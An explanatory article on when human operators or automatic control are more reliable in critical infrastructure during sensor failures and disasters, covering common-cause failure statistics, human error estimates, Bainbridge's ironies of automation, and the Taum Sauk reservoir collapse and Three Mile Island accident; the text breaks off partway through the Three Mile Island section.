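# Human operators and automatic control in critical infrastructure when sensors fail or disasters strike

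## How automation and operators fail, and how their reliability is compared

Power stations, dams, pipelines, railways, airliners and flood barriers run most of the time under automatic control, in which equipment or software reads sensors and acts without waiting for a person. Operators are the trained people who monitor and control these systems, on site or remotely. They supervise the automation, do the work it cannot do, and take over when it fails or disengages.

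Automatic control is faster and more consistent than people in the conditions its designers planned for. But it depends on accurate sensor readings and on the plant behaving as the designers expected, and a flood, earthquake or tsunami can disrupt both. Operators have sometimes then saved a plant that automation could not have. They have also made matters worse, sometimes by switching off equipment that was working correctly. Engineers and psychologists have disagreed for decades over whether to keep people in control, keep them as a backup, or design them out. They disagree partly about the probabilities of failure, which engineers calculate differently for machines and people, and partly about how automation affects the operators who remain.

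### The control loop

Automatic control works in a loop. A sensor measures something about the plant, such as the water level in a tank. The logic, which may be a relay circuit or a computer, compares the measurement with a target or a limit. An actuator, such as a valve or a pump motor, then changes the plant, and the sensor measures the result. A fault in any part breaks the loop, but when the sensor fails, the logic and the actuator keep working correctly on a false input. For example, if the level reading sticks at half full, the pump keeps running even after the tank overflows.

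Sensor failure covers missing, stuck, drifting and false readings, including readings from a healthy sensor that is in the wrong place or beyond its range. A missing signal is the easiest to handle, because designers can give the system a fail-safe state, such as closed valves or a stopped vehicle, that it enters when it loses power or signals. A wrong but plausible reading does not trigger that state. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. Among 346 level sensors, they counted 54 dangerous failures that the equipment had not detected itself. Of these, 41 were erratic or wrong measurements, and only 7 were sensors that had frozen, lost their signal or failed to respond. The count excludes faults that the equipment reported itself, which are also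 the faults a fail-safe design can catch. This exclusion probably explains why the count includes so few dead sensors.

Automatic protection is separate from automatic control and acts only when the system crosses a limit, to stop it or make it safe. On an oil platform, for example, an emergency shutdown system closes valves when the pressure or level leaves its safe range. Automatic control adjusts the system constantly, so its faults tend to show, but protection may do nothing for years, and a fault in it can stay hidden until the next test or emergency. Protection also needs its own sensors, since a single false reading would otherwise disable both. Norwegian regulations call for "sufficient independence" between safety barriers for this reason. Hauge and colleagues point out that separate barriers often share a technology, an environment and a maintenance routine, each of which makes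 them less independent.

### Shared failures

Engineers usually deal with unreliable sensors by installing several. If any two of three sensors can trigger a shutdown, one false alarm cannot stop the plant and one dead sensor cannot prevent a necessary stop. This works as long as the sensors fail independently. It does not protect against a common-cause failure, in which a single cause, such as flooding or a bad mounting, makes several supposedly independent parts fail.

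Engineers describe a common-cause failure by its root cause, which is the basic reason for the fault, and its coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several parts to it. If the same technician miscalibrates every level sensor on a vessel, the calibration error is the root cause and the shared technician is the coupling factor. Of the 54 level-sensor failures that Hauge and colleagues counted, 13 belonged to three shared events. In the largest, nine sensors gave wrong readings because their measuring principle did not suit the application. In another, two sensors had wrong values in their data sheet. In the third, two neighbouring sensors went wrong at the same time for no recorded reason.

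For process sensors as a group, the Norwegian researchers suggest that designers assume a shared fraction of 15%, compared with 6% in the industry's handbook. The data come from one country's industry, the rate varied widely between installations, and the maintenance records often omitted the cause. However, the researchers' figure was higher than the handbook's for every group of equipment they reviewed. They attribute about 40% of shared level-sensor failures to design, 35% to operation, maintenance and modification, and 25% to the environment. Most of these failures therefore begin with people, including designers and maintenance staff, whom a plant still needs when it has no operators in the control room.

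The share of environmentally caused failures that strike more than one component matters most in a natural disaster. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, estimated this share for each cause of failure, using records that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For environmental causes, which include fire, debris, abnormal temperatures and acts of nature, their starting estimates are two to three times the general ones. For some kinds of component, adding the observed events raises this to as much as sixteen times. These are averages over ordinary plant life, but when floodwater covers all three sensors in one pit, the share is close to 100%.

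### Two measures of reliability

Engineers measure the reliability of equipment by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. They estimate this from test records and real emergencies. Suppose a sensor develops hidden failures at a steady rate λ and technicians test it at intervals of length T. At a random moment, the average time since the last test is T/2, so the probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2. A sensor that has a hidden failure once in fifty years and is tested every year has a probability of 0.01. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* gives such values for US nuclear plants as probability distributions, because the records are consistent with a range of values.

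The method relies on counting past failures, and good plants have few. Ma and colleagues report 164 common-cause events at US nuclear plants in the five years from 1997 to 2001, and 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. Only two of the 13 were complete failures. The decline leaves the analysts with less data for their estimates, and they expect to need a new method. For a flood worse than any a plant has experienced, the plant's own record contains no events, so the estimate rests on judgement.

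The counterpart for people is human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Analysts commonly look this value up in the tables of a US nuclear handbook, but can use historical data instead, according to the textbook chapter *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)*. A newer NRC method divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, then calculates the probability from the ways each can fail and the conditions that make failure more likely. NRC staff have gathered error data from plant operation, simulators and the research literature to support the agency's methods.

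*The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) tested how well such estimates from human reliability analysis (HRA) predict the performance of real crews. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted, without knowing the results, how licensed crews would perform in simulated accidents. Fourteen crews then worked through the accidents in a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. The predicted error probabilities for the same task differed by up to about a hundredfold, even after the organisers set aside the highest and lowest predictions. No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic, so analysts cannot correct for a known bias. Many analyses underestimated the difficulty of the hardest tasks.

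*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a smaller follow-up at an American plant. All four crews failed the hardest task, and many of the analyst teams had again underestimated its difficulty. This time several teams used the same method, but their estimates for most tasks still differed by up to about a factor of ten, mainly because the methods left many decisions to the analyst's judgement.

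Observing more crews would improve estimates of human error, but slowly. If fourteen crews attempt a task and none fails, the true error probability could still be anywhere from 0.0001 (one failure in ten thousand attempts) to 0.13 (about one in eight), according to the NRC study.

The same experiments show how much operators' reliability depends on their instruments. In one accident, a tube broke inside a steam generator, a heat exchanger between the reactor's water and the turbine's steam, and crews had to find the damaged unit and isolate it. All fourteen crews succeeded when the instruments worked, but seven of the fourteen failed when the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were lost. In another accident, the steam generators were losing their water supply and two of three level readings were false. Seven of ten crews did not start emergency cooling before the steam generators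 boiled dry. They were absorbed in their written procedures and did not question the levels. Of the three crews that succeeded, only one did so by recognising the false readings. At least one of the others responded to a separate measurement, high pressure in the reactor's cooling system.

All seven late crews started the cooling before the simulated core was damaged. Most analysts had been too pessimistic, assuming that a crew that missed the first chance would probably miss the second. Unlike a flooded sensor, a crew can recover from its first failure by changing its mind when new information arrives.

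### A worked example

A pump fills a reservoir, and three identical level sensors guard against overfilling. When any two of them read high, the protection trips the pump, that is, stops it automatically. Each sensor has a probability of 0.01 of failing to read high when it should. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

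or about one demand in 3,300. Now let 10% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three. This is the simplest version of what engineers call the beta-factor model, in which the Greek letter β stands for the shared fraction. The shared part contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The independent part shrinks slightly, to about 0.00024, and the total is about 0.0012. Shared failures now account for four fifths of the risk. Replacing the 10% with the old Norwegian handbook value of 6% gives about 0.0009, and the revised value of 15% gives about 0.0017, so the revision alone doubles the estimate.

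Adding more sensors hardly helps. If a fourth is added and any two can still trip the pump, the protection fails only when three sensors fail. The independent part of the failure probability falls to about 0.000003, but the shared part stays at 0.001. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Common causes of failure* cites the international standard ISO 12489 for the general point that designers cannot keep lowering the probability of failure by adding copies of the same equipment.

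The example now adds an operator who fails one time in ten, close to the credit that safety standards commonly allow for a person's response to an alarm. Suppose also that a flood has an 80% chance of having disabled all three sensors, and that stress and confusion might raise the operator's error probability during the flood from 0.1 to 0.5. The 80% and 0.5 figures are invented.

| Who or what stops the pump | Chance of failure, ordinary day | Chance of failure, flood |
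|---|---|---|
| Automatic trip alone | 0.0012 | 0.80 |
| Operator alone, with evidence other than the sensors | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Automatic trip, backed by an operator who sees only the three sensors | 0.0010 | 0.80 |
| Automatic trip, backed by an operator with other evidence | 0.00012 | 0.08 to 0.40 |

On an ordinary day, the operator alone is about eighty times more likely to fail than the automatic trip. During the flood, the operator is the more reliable of the two. This reversal happens as soon as the chance that the water has disabled the sensors exceeds the operator's chance of error. An operator who serves as a backup but sees only the three sensors adds almost no protection. The operator may notice a problem when two sensors fail separately, because the third gives a different reading, but when all three fail together they give the same wrong reading. A backup operator who can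 also look at the water, or telephone someone who can, cuts the risk on an ordinary day by a factor of ten.

The table overstates the benefit of having an operator in two ways. It multiplies the two probabilities as if the flood could not affect both, but a real flood may also cut the lights, the telephone line and the road. It also leaves out any harm the operator could do. If the operator can override the automatic trip, meaning stop or reverse it, and wrongly does so once in a hundred demands, the ordinary-day figure in the last row rises from 0.00012 to about 0.01. That is about eight times the figure for the automatic trip with no operator.

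### Bainbridge's ironies

The example treats the operator's one in ten as a fixed property of a person. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how people control industrial processes, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the automation itself changes it. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of the one expected.

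Her argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as he can. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them. Removing the easy parts of the job also makes the difficult parts harder. The designer's own errors remain in the system and are another source of trouble.

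Automation takes away operators' practice. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas beginners overshoot and correct, so the plant swings around the target. This skill fades without use, and an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner when taking over. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Manual operators would also come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has no such preparation, and must do so when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

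Under automatic control, operators spend most of the day monitoring, which people do badly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they will, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and with more variables than they can follow. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

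Bainbridge gave both operators and automation a role, divided largely by how quickly a failure develops. Where shutdown is simple and inexpensive, she thought it should be automatic. A failure that develops within seconds requires a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. In somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have rehearsed many times on a realistic simulator. With still more time they can diagnose the fault, and people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Since no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. She also suggested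 that the most successful automated systems, which need intervention least often, might require the largest investment in training.

The five-page argument draws on earlier laboratory and industrial studies but includes no accident statistics. It is persuasive about the direction of each effect but gives little idea of the size. The effects should also vary from plant to plant because, as Bainbridge noted, operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of practice at controlling and thinking about the process.

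### Replies to Bainbridge

Barry Strauch, retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, tested the argument against accidents in his own *Ironies of Automation* (2017) and concluded that the problems remained unresolved after more than three decades. One of his cases closely resembles Bainbridge's description of a clumsy takeover. A cruise ship's captain and staff captain entered unsuitable settings into the automatic navigation system, causing the ship to wander, and then left the bridge. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, saw turns he could not explain and took manual control. His corrections made the ship swing more and more widely until it heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

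In another of his cases, the equipment gave a correct warning. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms sounded almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The controllers thought a harmless gap in the flow of oil had caused the alarms, and their supervisors agreed. They ran the pumps twice to close the supposed gap, for almost an hour and a half in total, and this pushed more oil out through the break. They believed this explanation for more than 17 hours, until a company employee at the site told them what had happened. The spill exceeded 800,000 gallons.

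Strauch's cases show that the failures Bainbridge predicted do occur, but not how often, because he drew them from accident reports, which rarely include operators who prevented an accident. He also observes that accidents in aviation, refining and nuclear power had become less frequent while automation spread, and he credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, among other things. Bainbridge's ironies are therefore compatible with automation that makes a system safer overall, because they concern trouble in the remaining cases, where people have to take over. Strauch adds that designers keep supplying more functions than operators can learn in the training their employers will pay for.

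The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker reply differently in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), where they object to treating people as unreliable components. They argue that designers plan for work as they imagine it, and the real work always differs. People adjust what they do to handle the difference, so their variability is "an indispensable asset", and attempts to remove it with stricter training, procedures or automation tend to increase the need for it. In one of their examples, anaesthetists had a new patient monitor that did not suit heart surgery. Before each operation the staff went through an elaborate routine of their own to rearrange the display, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen.

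Hollnagel and Dekker's argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often variability helps or hurts. It does reveal a limitation of human error probability. That measure counts departures from a defined task, so it does not record a success when an operator saves a plant by doing something nobody had defined. The Halden simulations give the argument some support. Crews with the same training and procedures handled the same accident in very different ways, and the NRC study found that these differences contributed to failures as well as successes.

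### Questions to ask of an event

The value of people in a particular emergency depends on what they can add to the automation. They may have evidence that doesn't come from the suspect sensors, such as a reading from a different kind of instrument, a view of the water or a report from a colleague at the site. They may change the goal, for instance by sacrificing expensive equipment to protect the public, when the automation can only pursue the goal it already has. They may improvise, using equipment for a purpose its designers never intended. They may also repair equipment or run it by hand after the automatic function has failed, which is known as human recovery. Software can use some independent evidence if designers give it other kinds of sensor, but splicing a cable or carrying a pump to a flooded building takes someone who can get there.

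Other questions concern the limits on what people could do. How much time did they have, and how much of it had passed before they realised that something was wrong? Did they misread true information, as the pipeline controllers did, or trust false information? Were they exhausted, frightened or busy with other alarms? Had they practised the task, or anything like it? It also matters whether people had disabled or misadjusted the equipment beforehand, because recovering from a failure they caused is weak evidence for keeping them in charge.

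The hardest question is what would have happened without the operators' intervention. Nobody sees the accident that a successful intervention may have prevented, or how the automation would have performed without a harmful one. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct this from recordings, physical calculations or a similar plant where people acted differently. Without such a comparison, a good outcome does not show that the operators helped, only that they did not prevent it.

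## The Taum Sauk reservoir, 2005: false level readings and nobody on site

Nobody was at the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri when it overflowed and collapsed in December 2005. Investigators could still estimate what a person on site might have changed, because the minute-by-minute level readings survived. They could also compare the collapse with an event eleven weeks earlier, when water came over the same wall while a worker was watching.

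### A reservoir with no spillway

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant, which stores energy by pumping water uphill. At night, when the grid had spare power, two pumps lifted water from a lower reservoir to an upper one on the flattened top of Proffit Mountain. During the day, the water ran back down through the same machines and generated up to 450 megawatts. A ring-shaped rock bank about a mile and a quarter long enclosed the upper reservoir, with a ten-foot concrete wall on top. The utility, AmerenUE, routinely filled the reservoir to more than halfway up the wall.

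The upper reservoir had no spillway to release surplus water safely. No river fed it, so only rain and the pumps could raise the level. The designers relied on several level controls to switch the pumps off, according to the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plant. Operators at AmerenUE's Osage plant, at the Lake of the Ozarks, started and stopped the pumps over a microwave link, on instructions from a dispatcher in St. Louis. They saw the water level only as a number and a graph.

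### How the sensors came to read low

In the autumn of 2004 AmerenUE lined the inside of the bank with plastic to reduce leaks, and replaced all the level instruments at the same time. Three pressure transmitters sat in a plastic pipe near the bottom. Each measured the pressure of the water above it, and the controller converted this into a water level, using a calculation that relied on the transmitter staying at a fixed height.

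The older instruments had been bolted to the concrete face. Bolts would have pierced the new liner, so the installers tied the pipe and three others beside it to two steel cables fixed only at the top and bottom of the slope. RIZZO's *Operation and Control at Taum Sauk*, a chapter of the investigation by AmerenUE's consultant, reports that the turnbuckles, threaded connectors joining the pipes to the cables, had no locking nuts and that several held by less than an inch of thread. Vibration from the flowing water unscrewed the turnbuckles, and the pipes began to bow sideways.

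The transmitters hung on cables from a box at the top of the wall, so when the pipe bent, it pulled them upward. With less water above them, they registered less pressure, and the controller displayed too low a level. After the collapse, AmerenUE measured a sideways bend of 14 feet, enough to lift the transmitters about three feet. The bend may have been larger during the night. All three transmitters shared the pipe, so this was a common-cause failure that averaging their readings could not correct.

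A separate mistake had already halved the safety margin. The bank had settled unevenly by one to two feet since the 1960s, lowering the wall and the old gauge attached to it. When staff filled the reservoir to 1,596 feet above sea level on that gauge, the water was actually at 1,595 feet, two feet below the lowest point of the wall. The new instruments at first gave true elevations, but AmerenUE kept the target of 1,596 feet and so began filling the reservoir a foot higher than before.

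### The backup probes

The plant also had two probes near the top of the wall to protect automatically against overfilling. Water touching a probe completed an electrical circuit. As first installed, either probe could stop the pumps, and both hung below the lowest point along the top of the wall.

On 30 November 2004, two weeks after the reservoir returned to service, the lower probe tripped a pump. The next day a consulting engineer added a delay, so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds before it could cause a trip. In February 2005 he changed the logic again so that both probes had to be wet. AmerenUE staff told FERC that the delay was meant to prevent waves from causing false trips. The engineer could only guess why he had required both probes to be wet; he thought it was to match a change to the probes that guarded against low water. FERC found no document explaining the technical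 reasons for either change. False trips mattered because an emergency stop strains the machinery and the water tunnel much more than a gradual one.

Someone also raised the probes, but investigators never established who or when. In September 2005 staff measured them at seven and four inches below the top of the wall. The wall beside the probes stood a foot higher than its lowest point, so both probes were above that point. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, the report of an independent FERC-appointed panel, counted 33 wall sections lower than the upper probe.

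| Level | Elevation (feet) | Relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop for the last pump, from October 2005 | 1,594.0 | 3 feet below |
| Normal full level after the 2004 work | 1,596.0 | 1 foot below |
| Backup probes as designed | 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 | 12 and 9 inches below |
| Backup probes as found | 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 | 5 and 8 inches above |
| Displayed level when the last pump stopped | 1,593.7 | 3 feet 4 inches below |
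| Estimated true peak level | 1,597.7 | 8 inches above |

The height of the probes mattered more than the logic. One pump raised the full reservoir by about three quarters of an inch a minute. At their original heights, the probes would have stopped the pump with almost nine inches to spare, even with the delay and the requirement that both be wet. At the heights where staff found them, the original logic, which needed only one wet probe, might have stopped the pump sooner, but only after water was flowing over the lowest section. Tests after the collapse showed that both probes worked.

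### The night of 13 December

The first pump started at 10:33 p.m. and the second at 11:13. At about 11:20 the displayed level dropped by a foot and a half within a minute, although both pumps were running. Over the next 20 minutes it showed a net rise of just over a foot, when the water should have risen about three feet. The pipes had probably shifted again. The controller recorded these readings but had no rule for detecting implausible ones, so it raised no alarm.

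At about 4:40 a.m. one pump stopped automatically, as planned. The operator at Osage stopped the other by hand at 5:15, following an instruction to finish just short of the automatic limit. This was the correct action for the displayed level of 1,593.7 feet. If the operator had not intervened, the automatic control would have stopped the pump about five minutes later, based on the same false reading.

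By then water had been running over the wall for some time, but estimates of how long differ. FERC calculated from the volume pumped that the overflow began at about 4:55, 21 minutes before the pump stopped. Hendron and colleagues looked for when the level began to rise more slowly and put the start at about 5:07, eight minutes before the pump stopped. *The 2005 upper Taum Sauk Dam failure* (Rogers, Watkins and Chung, 2010) gives six to seven minutes. Neither of the first two estimates is precise, because FERC had to know the starting volume and correct the pump data for the false readings, and Hendron and colleagues had to find a slight change of slope in noisy level data.

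A modest overflow was enough to destroy the bank. Water falling ten feet from the top of the wall hit the narrow crest at about 25 feet per second and eroded the rock fill, which contained much more sand and fine material than good practice allowed. Once a section of wall was undermined and tipped over, thousands of cubic feet of water per second could pour through the gap. The bank broke at about the time the pump stopped, and the breach grew to about 656 feet wide. FERC estimated that the flow peaked at 273,000 cubic feet per second within ten minutes and that the reservoir emptied in 25 minutes. The Missouri Department of Natural Resources' *Taum Sauk Upper Reservoir Dam Failure* (2005), a presentation from the week after the failure, gives a peak of 289,000 cubic feet per second and an emptying time of 12 minutes.

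More than a billion gallons of water went down the mountain into Johnson's Shut-Ins State Park. Courthouse News reported that the flood swept away the park superintendent's house and injured his family of five, but nobody died. The flood wrecked the park's campground, where it would probably have killed people on a summer night. The lower reservoir caught most of the water, which protected the town of Lesterville downstream.

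The remote operator was slow to learn of the collapse. By 5:25 the displayed level had fallen 45 feet in nine minutes. The operator logged abnormal readings at 5:38 and called the plant superintendent at 5:40. A minute later the county's emergency dispatcher took a call about water on a highway. AmerenUE had scheduled Taum Sauk's annual emergency drill for that day.

### What the staff already knew

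On the morning of 25 September 2005, the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves across the full upper reservoir. A visiting technician saw water coming over the northwest side, which a later email compared to Niagara Falls. He went to the plant, telephoned the Osage operator and asked him to start the generators to lower the water. The operator called the superintendent to confirm, and the first generator started roughly half an hour after the technician saw the overflow. The water had cut gullies up to a foot deep along the base of the wall, and repairs took 79 tons of gravel. The breach in December opened along the same stretch.

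Two days later the superintendent noticed damp patches on the wall and climbed onto a vehicle to look over it. The water was four inches from the top, although the instruments indicated a foot of clearance at the lowest point. Staff removed one transmitter from the average because it disagreed with the others, and added 0.4 feet to the displayed level. In early October they found the pipes bowed and realized that this was making the readings too low. According to an internal email, they lowered the automatic limit by two feet "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls."

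Staff also came close to discovering that the probes were too high. On 7 October, one of them pointed out in an email that if the water had really been four inches below the top of the wall, the lower probe should have detected it. The employee offered to lower the probes but thought their height had been chosen to avoid nuisance trips. The probes stayed where they were. AmerenUE had surveyed the wall in November 2004 and recorded the height of its lowest point to the hundredth of a foot, a figure that would have shown the probes were too high.

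The company planned to remount the pipes. It had a design by 25 October and all the materials by 23 November, but it had trouble scheduling a diver and postponed the work until a drawdown of the reservoir planned for spring 2006. Meanwhile, staff compared the display with the true water level once a week. Each check measured the error only on that day, and the mounting was still coming apart, so the fixed two-foot correction would be adequate only if the error did not grow much. AmerenUE did not tell FERC about the overflow, the bowed pipes or the changed settings until investigators found them after the collapse.

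Staff could also have detected the error from indoors, using a pressure gauge in the power station, at the bottom of the water tunnel, which indicated the reservoir level when the machines were idle. On the morning of 13 December it read 4.2 feet higher than the transmitters. That morning's pumping had ended at a displayed level of about 1,591.7 feet, so the water stayed just below the top of the wall. With the same error, filling to the level displayed the next night would have sent water over the wall. But the gauge was less accurate than the transmitters, and its readings had differed from theirs for much of the summer as the water warmed, so staff had some reason to ignore it.

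### Would a person at the reservoir have stopped the pumps?

A watchman who reacted only to water coming over the wall would probably have been too late. In September, about half an hour passed between the sighting and the start of the first generator. On 14 December, the wall breached at most 21 minutes after the first overflow, by the longest estimate. Stopping one pump is simpler than switching the plant to generation, so a watchman with a stop button might have needed only a minute or two. But he would first have had to notice the overflow in the dark, in rain and light snow, somewhere along more than a mile of wall.

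A person who compared the water with the display would have had much more time to act. If the readings were four feet low, the water passed the lowered limit of 1,594 feet at about 4:30 a.m., 25 to 40 minutes before it reached the low point of the wall. The mismatch was probably visible from shortly before midnight, when the pipes last shifted noticeably. Someone with a lamp, a painted scale on the liner and permission to stop the pumps would very likely have prevented the collapse. Checking the display against the water also suits a person better than watching the wall all night, given what Bainbridge wrote about vigilance.

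The operator at Osage had some of the same evidence, because the water level cannot stay flat for long while two pumps are running. Hendron and colleagues asked operators at Osage and St. Louis whether they had ever seen anything unusual on their graphs. Only one had, and he or she remembered the reading freezing "maybe once or twice" and being fixed by a call to have it reset. Software would have been better at detecting a flat reading during pumping. FERC suggested that an alarm for an abnormal rate of rise might have led an operator to investigate. This alarm would have needed no new sensors.

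Someone at the reservoir would have helped that night, but AmerenUE's staff had been there in daylight in September and October. They saw the true level, recognised that the sensors were reading low and knew why. They responded well to the visible emergency but poorly to the slower one, in which each adjustment let the plant keep running. A night watchman told to trust a two-foot correction might also have accepted a high water level. In September, staff had responded to a mismatch with the display by adjusting the software, and a watchman would have made a difference only if the response had been to stop the pumps.

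Cabin Creek in Colorado shows how much the outcome depended on the structure. Its upper reservoir, built at about the same time, also had no spillway and also overflowed from excessive pumping, but it survived. Its rock fill was clean and compacted, its outer slope was gentler, and its highest operating level was nine feet below the top of the wall.

### What the investigators blamed

The investigations agree closely on the physical events but emphasise different human decisions. The FERC staff report, written to supply the independent panel with facts, focuses mostly on how AmerenUE managed changes. The company had no formal process for approving or testing new control software, and the person who made a change was the only one who tested it. In September 2005 this allowed a misspelled label to disconnect one pump from the backup probes. The error did no harm in December only because that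 pump had already stopped. FERC's timeline also shows that the agency reviewed the plans for the 2004 liner without comment, though they included no design for the new instruments.

Hendron and colleagues identified several primary causes, including the failed sensor mounting, the misplaced probes, the narrow margin between the water and the top of the wall, the almost complete lack of visual checks and the missing spillway. They considered the weak rock fill secondary because it had held for 42 years while the water stayed inside the reservoir. They thought a spillway large enough to carry the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure, regardless of the sensor readings or whether anyone was watching.

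AmerenUE commissioned Paul C. Rizzo Associates' *Forensic Investigation and Root Cause Analysis* under federal rules and at FERC's request. It names instrument failure as the primary contributing cause and human error as the secondary one. The two are hard to separate, because the instruments failed through a poor mounting design and undocumented changes during installation. Rizzo examined the organisation more closely than the technical panel did. The technicians who inspected the reservoir did not know that its design called for two feet of clearance, so they could not recognise four inches as a warning sign. One superintendent was responsible for both power production and dam safety, and Rizzo recommended that the company consider separating the two roles. Rizzo also supposed that AmerenUE had felt able to delay the repair because it believed the probes would prevent an overflow.

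According to Courthouse News, an 85-page report by staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, attributed the collapse to the company's failure to repair faulty instruments and recommended that one person oversee safety at all its power plants. Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* describes employees telling state police that the probes hung too high for the water to reach, and reports that the company had readjusted them to keep the plant at full capacity. Ameren, AmerenUE's parent company, maintained that everyone involved had been "well-intentioned". The two accounts are compatible, since preventing false trips also kept the plant running.

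By the time of the state report, Ameren had paid $40 million towards the clean-up. It agreed in 2007 not to charge customers for rebuilding the reservoir, but later tried to recover the cost from them. The commission refused, according to *A fair and just decision*, a Southeast Missourian opinion piece that welcomed the ruling.

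## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators who switched off automation that was right

Unlike Taum Sauk, where nobody was there to notice that the pumps were running on false readings, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a licensed crew in the control room when its accident began on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. The emergency pumps started automatically, as designed, but within minutes the crew cut their flow almost to nothing. Much of the reactor core melted. The accident is the best-known case against relying on operators, because the core would very probably have survived if they had left the pumps alone.

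### How the reactor was cooled

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised-water reactor supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. Water in a closed primary loop, kept at about 150 atmospheres so that it would not boil, carried heat away from the core. This water heated a separate supply, the feedwater, in two steam generators, and the feedwater turned to steam and drove the turbine. After the nuclear reaction stops, radioactive decay still produces heat, at first about 6% of full power, so the core needs cooling long after shutdown.

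Water expands and contracts with temperature, so the primary loop had a surge tank called the pressurizer, about half full of water with a cushion of steam above. A relief valve at the top opened automatically when the pressure rose too high and was supposed to close when the pressure fell. If the relief valve stuck open, operators could shut a block valve between it and the tank. If the loop lost water and the pressure dropped too far, automatic protection started two high-pressure injection pumps, which together forced in about 1,000 gallons a minute.

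### The first minutes

Shortly after 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97% power, the feedwater pumps stopped. The probable cause was water leaking into the compressed-air system that worked some of the valves, a fault that had occurred at least twice before. The plant responded normally at first. The turbine shut down, the pressure in the primary loop rose, the relief valve opened, and after eight seconds the reactor shut itself down. The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the event, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

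A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that opened the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only the command sent to the valve, and nothing on the panel measured the valve's position.

Backup feedwater pumps also started automatically, but closed valves blocked both of their lines. Staff had shut these valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. Two panel lights showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. After eight minutes, an operator found the valves closed and opened them. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that this delay added to the confusion but did not significantly affect the outcome.

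Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure started the injection pumps, but the water level in the pressurizer kept rising. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, stopped one pump and reduced the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He told the commission that the rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive". About a minute after he cut the flow, water in the primary loop began to boil. The crew then drained more water from the loop to lower the pressurizer level.

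### Why the level was high

The level gauge was probably accurate, but it measured the water in the pressurizer. The operators needed to know how much water was over the core, and no instrument measured that. The older NRC *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that they judged the core's water level from the pressurizer's. This usually worked, because the pressurizer stood above the rest of the loop and would normally empty first.

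A leak from the top of the pressurizer reverses the relationship. Steam escapes, the pressure falls, and the water in the reactor starts to boil. The bubbles push water out of the reactor into the pressurizer, so its level rises while the loop as a whole empties. Devanney writes in *A Little Background*, an account of the accident and the events that led to it, that the pipe connecting the two dipped like the drain under a sink, which kept steam in the reactor from escaping into the pressurizer. The gauge worked, but it measured the water level in the pressurizer rather than in the reactor. The injection pumps responded to pressure, which was better evidence of a leak.

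### Why the operators did not see the leak

The operators' instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely with water, which is called "going solid". Without a cushion of steam, the pressure becomes hard to control and can damage the system. Devanney reports that the training simulator stopped if a trainee let this happen. It was also programmed so that pressure and level always moved together. The crew now saw a high level and a low pressure, a combination they had never seen in the plant or on the simulator. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, had never seen it either.

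More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and although most were accurate, few were useful. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the other operator, Craig Faust, told the commission. Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues point out in *Bring Buttons Back* (2026) that the printer logging the plant's status produced one line at a time and fell too far behind to help.

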